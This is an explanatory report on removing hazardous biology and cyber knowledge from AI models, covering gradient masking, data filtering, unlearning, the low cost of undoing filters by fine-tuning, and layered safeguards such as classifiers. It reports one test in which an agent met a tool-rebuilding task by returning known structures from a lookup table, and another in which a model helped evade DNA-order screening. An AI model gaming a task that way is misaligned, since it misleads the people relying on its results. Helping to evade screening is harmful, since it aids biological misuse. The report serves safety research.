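*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to control which weights each text can change, without throwing data away. After each prediction, training computes a gradient, which shows how each weight should change to improve the prediction. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, blocks some of these changes depending on the text. The original version blocked the signal as it travelled back through the network, which also distorted the changes to other weights. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the whole gradient and then set parts of it to zero, a variant they call selective gradient masking.

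One approach reserves a small part of every layer for the material to be removed. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the reserved part was 1 of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. The training text falls into three groups.

| Training text | When the model predicts | When the weights change | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | Uses all weights | Changes to general weights are set to zero | Removable only |
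| Not confidently labelled | Uses all weights | Nothing is blocked | Removable and general |
| Labelled as harmless | Removable weights are switched off | Nothing is blocked | General only |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. This does little damage because the developer switched them off for harmless text during training, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.

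Text without a confident label may include hazardous documents that the classifier missed. A document that a filter misses trains the whole network, but with gradient masking, much of its effect still goes to the removable weights. Once those weights have specialised in a subject, they contribute much of the prediction for text about it, so they receive much of the correction. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found that unlabelled text on the forbidden subject mainly changed the removable weights.

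To measure how much leaks through, they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

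The Wikipedia model had 254 million weights, and Shilov and colleagues wanted to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with a narrow filter that dropped only biology articles and a broad one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Like the slowdown, the table converts each model's loss into computing. It shows how much less computing, as a percentage, an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well.

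| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

A figure of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown and 99% to a 100-fold one. Negative figures are gains, because the filtered models used the computing saved on biology to learn other subjects. Gradient masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the broad filter, though much more than the narrow one. Its loss on general subjects was equivalent to using 5% or 6% less computing. The team saw much the same pattern when they removed military knowledge instead of biology.

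Selective gradient masking resisted relearning far better than unlearning did, but no better than filtering. A model unlearned with RMU regained the original model's level in biology after fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text, whereas the gradient-masked model needed 92 million. Models trained on filtered data needed 92 million with the broad filter and 85 million with the narrow one. Because gradient masking leaves a model slightly weaker overall, Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early to match its general ability. The gradient-masked model recovered biology faster than the narrowly filtered one at first, and then the two followed the same course. They take the faster start as a sign that gradient masking had removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

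### Starting from a finished model

Filtering and gradient masking do not help a developer whose model is already trained. One alternative is to follow unlearning with distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the unlearned one without copying the knowledge still hidden inside it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can match a model trained only on harmless data. Lee's largest models had about 500 million weights, and O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee's attacks stopped at 500 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 10,000 in O'Brien's own test. Distillation could also pass on any knowledge that still shows in the unlearned model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that many unlearned models still rank the right answers first, so the choice of unlearning method would matter.

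In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the router picked more often for hazardous text than for general text. They then trained the model further so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the old ones, and they trained the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. They could then delete the new experts, much as Shilov and colleagues delete their reserved weights.

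Much of the knowledge remained, some in the original experts and some in parts of the network that this training had not changed. Jin and colleagues used a light round of RMU to suppress it. These are the WMDP biology scores at each stage, including after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instruction text without life-science material.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
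| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, with the experts put back for fine-tuning and then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, but fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The deletion removes something specific. In Intern-S2, the score was 64.3% after deleting the new experts, but about 79% after deleting the same number of randomly chosen original ones. However, much of the low score before fine-tuning comes from RMU, whose effects fine-tuning readily undoes.

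Jin and colleagues emphasise their result from putting the new experts back during fine-tuning. The router then sent text related to the forbidden subject to those experts, and deleting them again removed much of what the model had relearned. This suits a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the public version does not have the deleted experts, so the results without them are a better guide to what happens after release. In that case, the models regained between 57% and 68% of the original's lead over guessing, even though they were fine-tuned on harmless text. RMU alone did worse, losing nearly all its effect in two of the three models. The method worked better in cybersecurity, where all three models scored about 36% after fine-tuning without the experts, compared with original scores between 50.8% and 58.9%.

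### One training run, two versions

Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed capabilities, so a vaccine laboratory gets the same reduced model as everyone else. Localisation could avoid this by letting the developer give vetted researchers the full model and delete the reserved weights from the version for everyone else.

It is difficult to make both the full and reduced versions good. With Shilov and colleagues' standard settings, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the deletion, because confining biology to so few weights made it hard to learn. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computing. Relaxing the restrictions lowered that figure to 30%, but the reduced version then forgot less (88% instead of 99%). Jin and colleagues came closer to making both versions good. After fine-tuning, their full versions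 scored only 2.3 to 6.0 points below ordinary models on WMDP, though their public versions still held some of the knowledge.

A developer can also make a second version for trusted users by continuing to train the filtered model on the missing material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that this would be fairly efficient for the developer but would still take an attacker a lot of resources. Both would follow the same process, so the difference depends on the attacker lacking good text or computing power.

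### From small models to large ones

Most of these results come from models far smaller than the best current ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-weight models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP, and they tested them with exam questions, not as chat assistants. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Jin and colleagues used much stronger models, but these were already trained, so their experiments cannot show how well filtering or gradient masking during pretraining would work at that scale.

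These methods may work better on larger models. As models grew, the slowdown from token filtering increased and leakage under gradient masking shrank. But larger models also learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the planting of malicious documents in training data, in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A filter that misses 2% of hazardous documents lets through 100 times as many when the collection is 100 times as large. A filter good enough for a small model might therefore fail for a large one.

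These findings may not conflict, because the slowdown describes average performance across a whole field such as medicine, while an attacker may need a few specific facts that a handful of documents could teach. Medicine and biology are also much more common in ordinary text than instructions for making weapons, so success in filtering them may not carry over to rarer material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that filtering works better as models grow, but starts to work worse once they can learn from the few samples the filter misses or from examples they find with a search tool.

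The companies that could test this on the largest models publish little about it. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on the study with O'Brien, says that such research is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups. She says the companies could certainly do it, but that outsiders don't know whether they do. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mention such filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

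## What removal adds to closed models and to open ones

The value of removal depends on what other safeguards an attacker faces. Developers run a closed model's safeguards themselves and can change them at any time. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off most of its safeguards, so removal has to provide more of the protection, and it has to withstand people who can retrain the model.

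### The layers around a closed model

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the safeguards that leading developers use. Developers can leave dangerous text out of pretraining and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in use, they monitor requests and control who has access. They also test the model before release, which helps them decide how strict the other measures should be.

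An attacker has to get past every layer, which matters because no single layer is reliable. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally good, each would succeed about 7% of the time. The update gives this figure alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how often someone could get hazardous biological information out of a chatbot.

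Anthropic combines safeguards with restricted access for its strongest models. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers questions to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics. Anthropic set this safeguard conservatively and accepted that it would catch some harmless requests, though it triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. The November versions also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

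Passing a question to a weaker model has some of the effect of removal, but only when the safeguard recognises the question as sensitive. A well-disguised question still reaches the full model, and removal would add protection in those cases.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, and Mythos exists for people who need the hazardous knowledge, so Anthropic would have to keep two sets of weights to remove it from Fable alone. Knowledge localisation could make this cheaper if it works on models of this size.

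Removal can't protect against someone who dishonestly passes the vetting for a trusted-access programme, because the programme exists to provide the hazardous knowledge. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* observes that biological risk evaluations have concentrated on standard releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently.

### Behind the classifiers

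Removal would matter most when other safeguards fail, and one recently failed without anyone attacking it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship, which shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio tested them in the three weeks before the flagship's release in November 2026. One benchmark tests whether an agent can evade the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

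With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky but still a problem, because the same help could work for a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. In the versions with full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout.

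A member of the public would therefore have met a refusal at every stage. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter because attackers may trick the classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted users. The result also shows that those refusals can easily change between versions of a model while its abilities stay much the same. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the screening benchmark, close to its predecessor's 72.8%. With only the classifiers off, the first version scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Removal aims to lower scores like these, so that a model reveals less hazardous knowledge when its refusals fail.

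Classifiers also change after release. SecureBio now regularly runs BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% of the hazardous prompts to about 80% in roughly a month. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes both changes to the outer safeguards, not to the models themselves.

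The Opus 5.5 result shows that mistakes are easier to correct with classifiers than with removal. Anthropic had been blocking most of the harmless and borderline questions and could correct much of that within days. If a developer removes too much knowledge from a model's weights, honest users go without it until the developer supplies a different version. But loosening a filter won't release knowledge that the model lacks.

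### What developers report

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering, targeted unlearning and distillation as ways to keep a model from having harmful abilities. Several developers report filtering their training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call the practice widespread and cite as examples Meta's Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, both open-weight models.

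No leading developer is known to rely on unlearning as a main safeguard for a released model, probably because it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it and to damage the model's knowledge of related subjects that honest customers pay for. A classifier can block many of the same requests without changing the model's weights. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that the developers of the strongest language models rely heavily on this kind of filtering when their models are in use.

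For a closed model, then, removal would be a backstop for requests that get past the other layers. It would also limit the damage if someone stole the weights, since the thief could run the model without the developer's classifiers, as anyone can with an open model.

### Biology models that anyone can download

The case for removal is strongest for models that developers cannot control after release. Many of these are specialised models rather than chatbots. They include biology models trained on DNA or protein sequences, which researchers use to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones. Epoch AI found safeguards on 95% of the strongest language models but on only 1.4% of other biological AI models.

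The developers of two prominent open biology models filtered their training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why releasing the weights is acceptable. Because nobody can reverse a release, it matters how long the filter remains effective.

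The evidence on filtering Evo 2's training data was already mixed. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, presents BioRiskEval, a set of tests for open biology models. Scale AI, which took part in the research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. In another study, fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

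### Leaving viruses out of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered models side by side. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in a protein's sequence, where each letter stands for an amino acid. The team used the design of ESM-2, a common open family of these models, and trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights. Each model processed about 315 billion tokens, drawn from up to 49.5 million proteins.

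The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the collection. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, or 4.8% of the collection. The team then tested the models on viral and non-viral proteins by having them predict hidden letters, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

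Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and did almost no harm elsewhere. In the model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, so the model gave the correct letter about 15% less probability on average. Loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. The team also measured how closely each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 as a perfect match. Removing all viral proteins lowered this score by 0.124 for viruses in the largest model, but the drop was not statistically significant in models below 650 million weights. In the folding task, the largest model scored 2.8 percentage points lower on viral proteins and 0.6 higher on others.

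The filter's effect also grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the ranking of viral mutations by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the improvement was 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it.

The losses were uneven, however. Among the virus families with enough test sequences to measure, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to letter prediction in the largest model. That model's score for ranking mutations in influenza's family fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could remove the most skill there. A filter that works well on average can therefore do very little to reduce a model's skill with a particular virus that worries biosecurity experts. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues do not claim to know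 how much that skill would help someone cause harm.

### The price of putting it back

The team next fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. On letter prediction and mutation ranking, the models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than half a percent of what they had processed in pretraining.

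The most expensive recovery, letter prediction in the largest model, took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ calculations. On an H100, a common chip for AI work, that takes 12 to 20 hours and costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The table applies the same conversion to the other model sizes.

| Weights in the model | Cost to recover letter prediction | Cost to recover mutation ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
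| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

On individual sets of laboratory measurements, the recovered models could still score as much as 0.136 below the unfiltered ones. They also became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but not by enough to deter someone who only cared about viruses.

Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored some of its lost ability to rank viral mutations. Its score rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, though an unfiltered model given the same extra training still scored 0.091 higher. General knowledge about proteins evidently carries over to viruses to some extent, and filtering out viral data cannot prevent that.

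Larger models cost more to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. The cost rose roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion weights. At that rate, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but little for an organised group. This projection is for a model a hundred times the size of the largest they trained. The share of pretraining needed for recovery also grew with size in the protein models, but it shrank with size in the medical experiments of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

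Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100. O'Brien's team had needed about 17 hours on two H200 chips for four fine-tuning runs, so one full run would take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues treat that run as enough to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, the length of that same run. The estimate may therefore be the price of the longest attack O'Brien's team tried, and a full reversal could cost more. Even at ten times the price, the cost of computing alone would not stop a determined person.

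### Hostile data and the skill to use it

Defenders of filtering argue that it can still help protect open models, even though the computing needed to reverse it costs less than a pair of shoes. They say an attacker also needs the right text to train on and the skill to train a model, and that these are harder to get than computing.

The protein study is a poor guide to the cost of data because its price excludes finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but warn that it may not hold for other kinds of data. Nobody publishes an organized collection of practical advice on making weapons. The $200,000 spent on writing WMDP supports the view that carefully checked hostile data is expensive, but it doesn't show what a reversal would cost, because an attacker might make do with unsorted research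 papers.

Restricting access to data could also become a safeguard. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, a model with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. Knowledge of one family did not readily substitute for data on another. This supports proposals to restrict access to a narrow set of newly produced data on dangerous pathogens, because an attacker without that data could not easily teach it to a filtered model. Such restrictions would not cover sequences that are already public.

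Maiwald and colleagues accept that some people may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Uplift trials study such novices, and a filter could stop them even if it fails against experts. But a novice can now ask a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs on its own, to do the technical work. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that such agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying biological AI tools or building harmful ones.

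In October 2026, the AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested a related ability by asking coding agents to rebuild three published biology tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). The agents received each tool's training data and either the abstract or the full text of its paper, and had 12 hours on one GPU without internet access. The team scored each rebuilt tool on one measure from the original publication, as a percentage of the original tool's score. These are the average scores of the four agents with the full paper.

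| Tool | Purpose | Score against the original | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed closed-source tool | Designing drug-like molecules | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finding protein sequences that fit a given shape | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein structures | No clear success | $31.24 |

Scores above 100% mean that an agent optimised hard for one measure, not that it built a better tool. Memory may also have helped the agents on ProteinMPNN, because the tool's code has been public since 2022. An automated judge found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known protein structures from a lookup table, which was not the task. The original RFdiffusion3 training code also scored zero when the team ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware, so the agents' failure may be partly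 due to the time limit.

Fine-tuning an existing model is usually easier than designing and training a new one from a description, so an agent that can rebuild ProteinMPNN for about $20 could probably help a novice retrain a filtered model. Closed agents may refuse, as Claude Fable 5 did when the team tried to include it, but two of the four agents that did the work were open-weight models. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) similarly concludes that controlling access to a private tool protects less if an agent can rebuild it from public information.

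The agents received their training data ready-made, so ReproBAIT weakens the argument that undoing a filter takes too much skill, but leaves largely intact the argument that the necessary data is hard to get. Weapons-related text may be hard to assemble, so for that material the data is now the better reason to think that a filter would be hard to undo.

Open release also means that if one person restores the missing knowledge and posts the altered weights online, everyone else can download them without any skill or data. The developer can't prevent this, although websites that host models could take such copies down.

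### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people try to get hazardous help from a closed model and 5% get past its refusals and classifiers. That leaves 50. If the developer has also removed the knowledge, and the removal stops 80% of those 50, then 10 people get what they wanted.

Now suppose the same 1,000 people download an open-weight model. All of them get past the safeguards. If 30% manage to undo the removal by retraining, those 300 people have the knowledge back. The removal stops 80% of the other 700 and fails against 140. In total, 440 people succeed. As a formula, the share who succeed is

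u + (1 − u) × (1 − s)

where u is the share who undo the removal and s is the share of the rest whom it stops.

| Model | Succeed without removal | Succeed with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 50 | 10 |
| Open, 30% undo the removal | 1,000 | 440 |
| Open, 90% undo it or download a restored copy | 1,000 | 920 |

On these figures, removal stops 560 people in the open case and only 40 in the closed one, so it does far more good where nothing else protects the model. Yet the open model with removal still helps almost nine times as many people as the closed model without it. Removal can make an open release safer, but not as safe as a closed one.

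The figure for closed models is probably optimistic, because people who get past refusals and classifiers are likely to be more skilled than average, and so better at supplying the knowledge a model lacks. If removal stopped only 40% of them, 30 people would succeed instead of 10.

Counting people can also mislead, because some are more dangerous than others. Suppose each of the 300 who can retrain the open model has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with its help, and each of the other 700 has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of attacks is then 6.7 without removal and 6.14 with it, a fall of only 8%, even though removal leaves 56% fewer people with the knowledge. If all 1,000 people were equally likely to succeed, expected attacks would fall by 56%. The benefit of removal therefore depends heavily on whether the people who can retrain a model can also do the laboratory work. Those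 are different skills, and an organised group is more likely than a lone novice to have both.

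## Knowledge a model can look up, work out or needs for honest work

Retraining puts removed knowledge back into a model's weights. But a model can also use knowledge that was never in its weights, either because someone gives it a document or because it works the knowledge out from what it does know. Even a perfect removal method would leave both routes open. Closing them would make the model less useful for honest work, since much of the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a doctor or a programmer.

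### Looking it up

A model's context is everything it reads while answering, including the user's question, attached documents and web search results. If a user pastes in the rules of a card game invented that morning, the model can play it even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether in-context learning can get around pretraining data filtering. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a 1,000-question multiple-choice test from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard at first but trivial after reading the abstract. Each model answered the questions both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

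The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book test. Filtering had kept the facts out of the filtered models' weights but left them able to understand text that contained those facts. Models that had undergone circuit breaking did badly even when given the answer, because that method scrambles a model's processing of the whole subject. The two safeguards therefore block different attacks, but no model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it, which undoes circuit breaking, and then supplied the abstract, which contains the facts that filtering withheld.

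The combined attack requires the ability to fine-tune the model, so the two safeguards could still help protect a closed model. But if circuit breaking stops a model from using a passage about a virus, the model will probably also fail to summarise that passage for a vaccine researcher.

The open-book test is also easier than an attacker's real task, because the model is handed a single paragraph that contains the answer. The result shows that a filtered model can answer questions from an abstract it is given, but not that it could find the relevant papers, notice where they disagree and turn them into a plan.

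O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool could use the search tool without the model. A model that knows nothing about a subject except what it has just looked up would add little. This reply is convincing when the attacker needs a single fact from a single abstract, but less so when the hard part is understanding the search results. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with models did far better than novices with only the internet. Those models were unfiltered, however, so some of the advantage came from knowledge in their weights, and the study can't be used to work out how much.

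Agents have since made the search much cheaper. In the patient-sample test on bede.im, the open-weight models worked without help, using tools to search for and open papers. Each attempt took 3 to 27 minutes and cost 4 cents to a dollar, and the expert scored the reports at 60% to 85%. The testers chose the question partly because little had been published about the mechanism and the explanation is counterintuitive. The reports were factually very accurate, and most models reasoned their way to a plausible mechanism. Their most common mistake was repeating a claim from a paper that did not support it.

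A person could have run the same searches, but an untrained person would be unlikely to produce a report of that quality in half an hour. For work like this, a search tool alone now looks less useful than a model with search. The test doesn't settle the matter, because it covered one question and had no comparison group of people searching alone. The models had also learned ordinary biology in pretraining. A filtered agent with the same tools might do much worse, depending on how much general biology its filter had left in.

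Searching also finds only published material. The developer of a closed model usually runs the search tool, so it can screen the results, but the user of an open-weight model can supply any documents they like.

### Working it out

A model can also regain removed knowledge without looking it up. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical model that has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big, striped cat is a tiger, and that a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs them for zebras. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it.

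They write the general claim as

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after removal, and x is a question about the removed subject. With a suitable prompt in front of the question, the altered model answers much as the original did. Shumailov and colleagues stress that this applies even to exact unlearning, where the developer retrains the model from scratch without the offending text. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* holds that hazardous knowledge calls for forgetting of just that depth, whereas for copyrighted text it may be enough to suppress the output, and it finds no method that reliably forgets so deeply. If Shumailov and colleagues are right, a method that did would still not be enough by itself.

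*UnUnlearning* argues from definitions and examples and reports no experiment. Its tiger example is an easy case because only the concept was removed, while a real filter also removes many of the facts from which someone might rebuild it. The user also has to know what a tiger is to describe one. A novice who doesn't know what is missing can't supply it, so this route, like retraining, favours people who already know a good deal.

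The user's description isn't always necessary. A model that knows that whales are mammals and that mammals breathe air can work out that whales breathe air, even if a developer has removed that third fact. The developer has three options, and each has a drawback:

- Remove one of the first two facts as well. The model then no longer knows that whales are mammals, or that mammals breathe air, and gives worse answers about harmless things.
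- Remove the model's ability to draw conclusions, which would make it useless.
- Block this one conclusion and allow all others. Networks tend to learn simple general rules, so an exception like this is hard to train. It is likely either to be shallow, in which case a rephrased question gets past it, or to spread to conclusions that the developer wanted to keep.

Removing a conclusion from a model protects less as models get better at reasoning, even if the removal itself never weakens, because they can more reliably derive the conclusion again. Suppose a model gets each step of a derivation right 95% of the time and the steps are independent. It will complete a three-step derivation 86% of the time and a twenty-step one 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figures are 97% and 82%. Small gains in reliability therefore make long derivations much more feasible, and an agent that can check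 its intermediate results will do better than these figures.

Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a particular fact, can be fairly localised, but a capability combines many pieces, sometimes from different subjects. They expect the influence of particular training examples to be easiest to remove, knowledge spread over many documents to be harder, and abilities that combine knowledge with general reasoning to be hardest.

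A model that has lost a rare, isolated fact can't work it out from the rest of what it knows. For example, nothing else it knows implies the year in which a particular village hall opened. The same is true of many experimental results. Theory may narrow down which of a thousand variants of a laundry enzyme works best in cold water, but somebody has to measure it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. But protein models can already predict the effects of some mutations that researchers once had to measure, so the set of facts that can't be worked out is shrinking.

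Hazardous biology includes both knowledge that a model must look up and knowledge that it can work out. One of the sample WMDP questions that O'Brien and colleagues print asks what a particular experiment found, which reasoning alone would not reveal. Another asks what general qualities something needs to serve a certain purpose, which a well-informed reader could work out. Removal should last longer for the first kind.

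Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it, and that removing knowledge can't replace this. They expect filters to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. Their conclusion is more worrying for open-weight models than they make explicit, since whoever runs the model can leave the filters out.

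### Honest users in biology

A developer could respond by removing more, including harmless facts from which a model might work out the dangerous ones. But that would make the model less useful to people who need those facts for honest work. Doctors treating poisoning need to know how toxins act, and vaccine researchers need to know how viruses enter cells.

In biology, the loss of useful knowledge can be kept fairly narrow. RMU damaged Zephyr-7B's performance far more in virology than in college biology, so most users other than virologists would hardly notice, though the loss is serious for virologists. They are relatively few and mostly work for institutions that can vouch for them, so a developer can offer them a separate version of the model.

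O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to serve trusted users. A developer could filter a closed model's training data, keep the sensitive papers in a database, and let the model consult the database only when a trusted user is asking. This would make use of the weakness in the open-book test. It only works for knowledge that fits into documents, and it doesn't help users of open-weight models, because the developers can't tell who those users are.

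### Why cybersecurity is harder

In cybersecurity, nearly everyone who writes software needs the dangerous knowledge. A programmer who builds a web form asking for someone's age has to consider what the program will do with a blank, a word or a number 300 digits long. An attacker asks the same question. Both need much the same understanding to find a flaw, whether they intend to repair it or exploit it.

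Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, two skills that people often confuse in public discussion. Developing an exploit means turning a known weakness into a way to make the software do something its owner never authorised. Defenders need to be able to find weaknesses, so a developer hoping to remove only the harmful part would target exploit development.

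The review examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of them test exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend.

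The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The startup AISLE reports that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

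Even so, Epoch AI judges that a lower rate of false alarms was one of Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws. It attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and so saves software maintainers time on false reports. The curl result, with four false alarms to one real flaw, fits this poorly, although curl's maintainers did not consider the false alarms numerous. If Epoch AI is right, removing the ability to develop exploits would also make a model worse at defence, and the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them is a poor guide to what a developer could safely remove.

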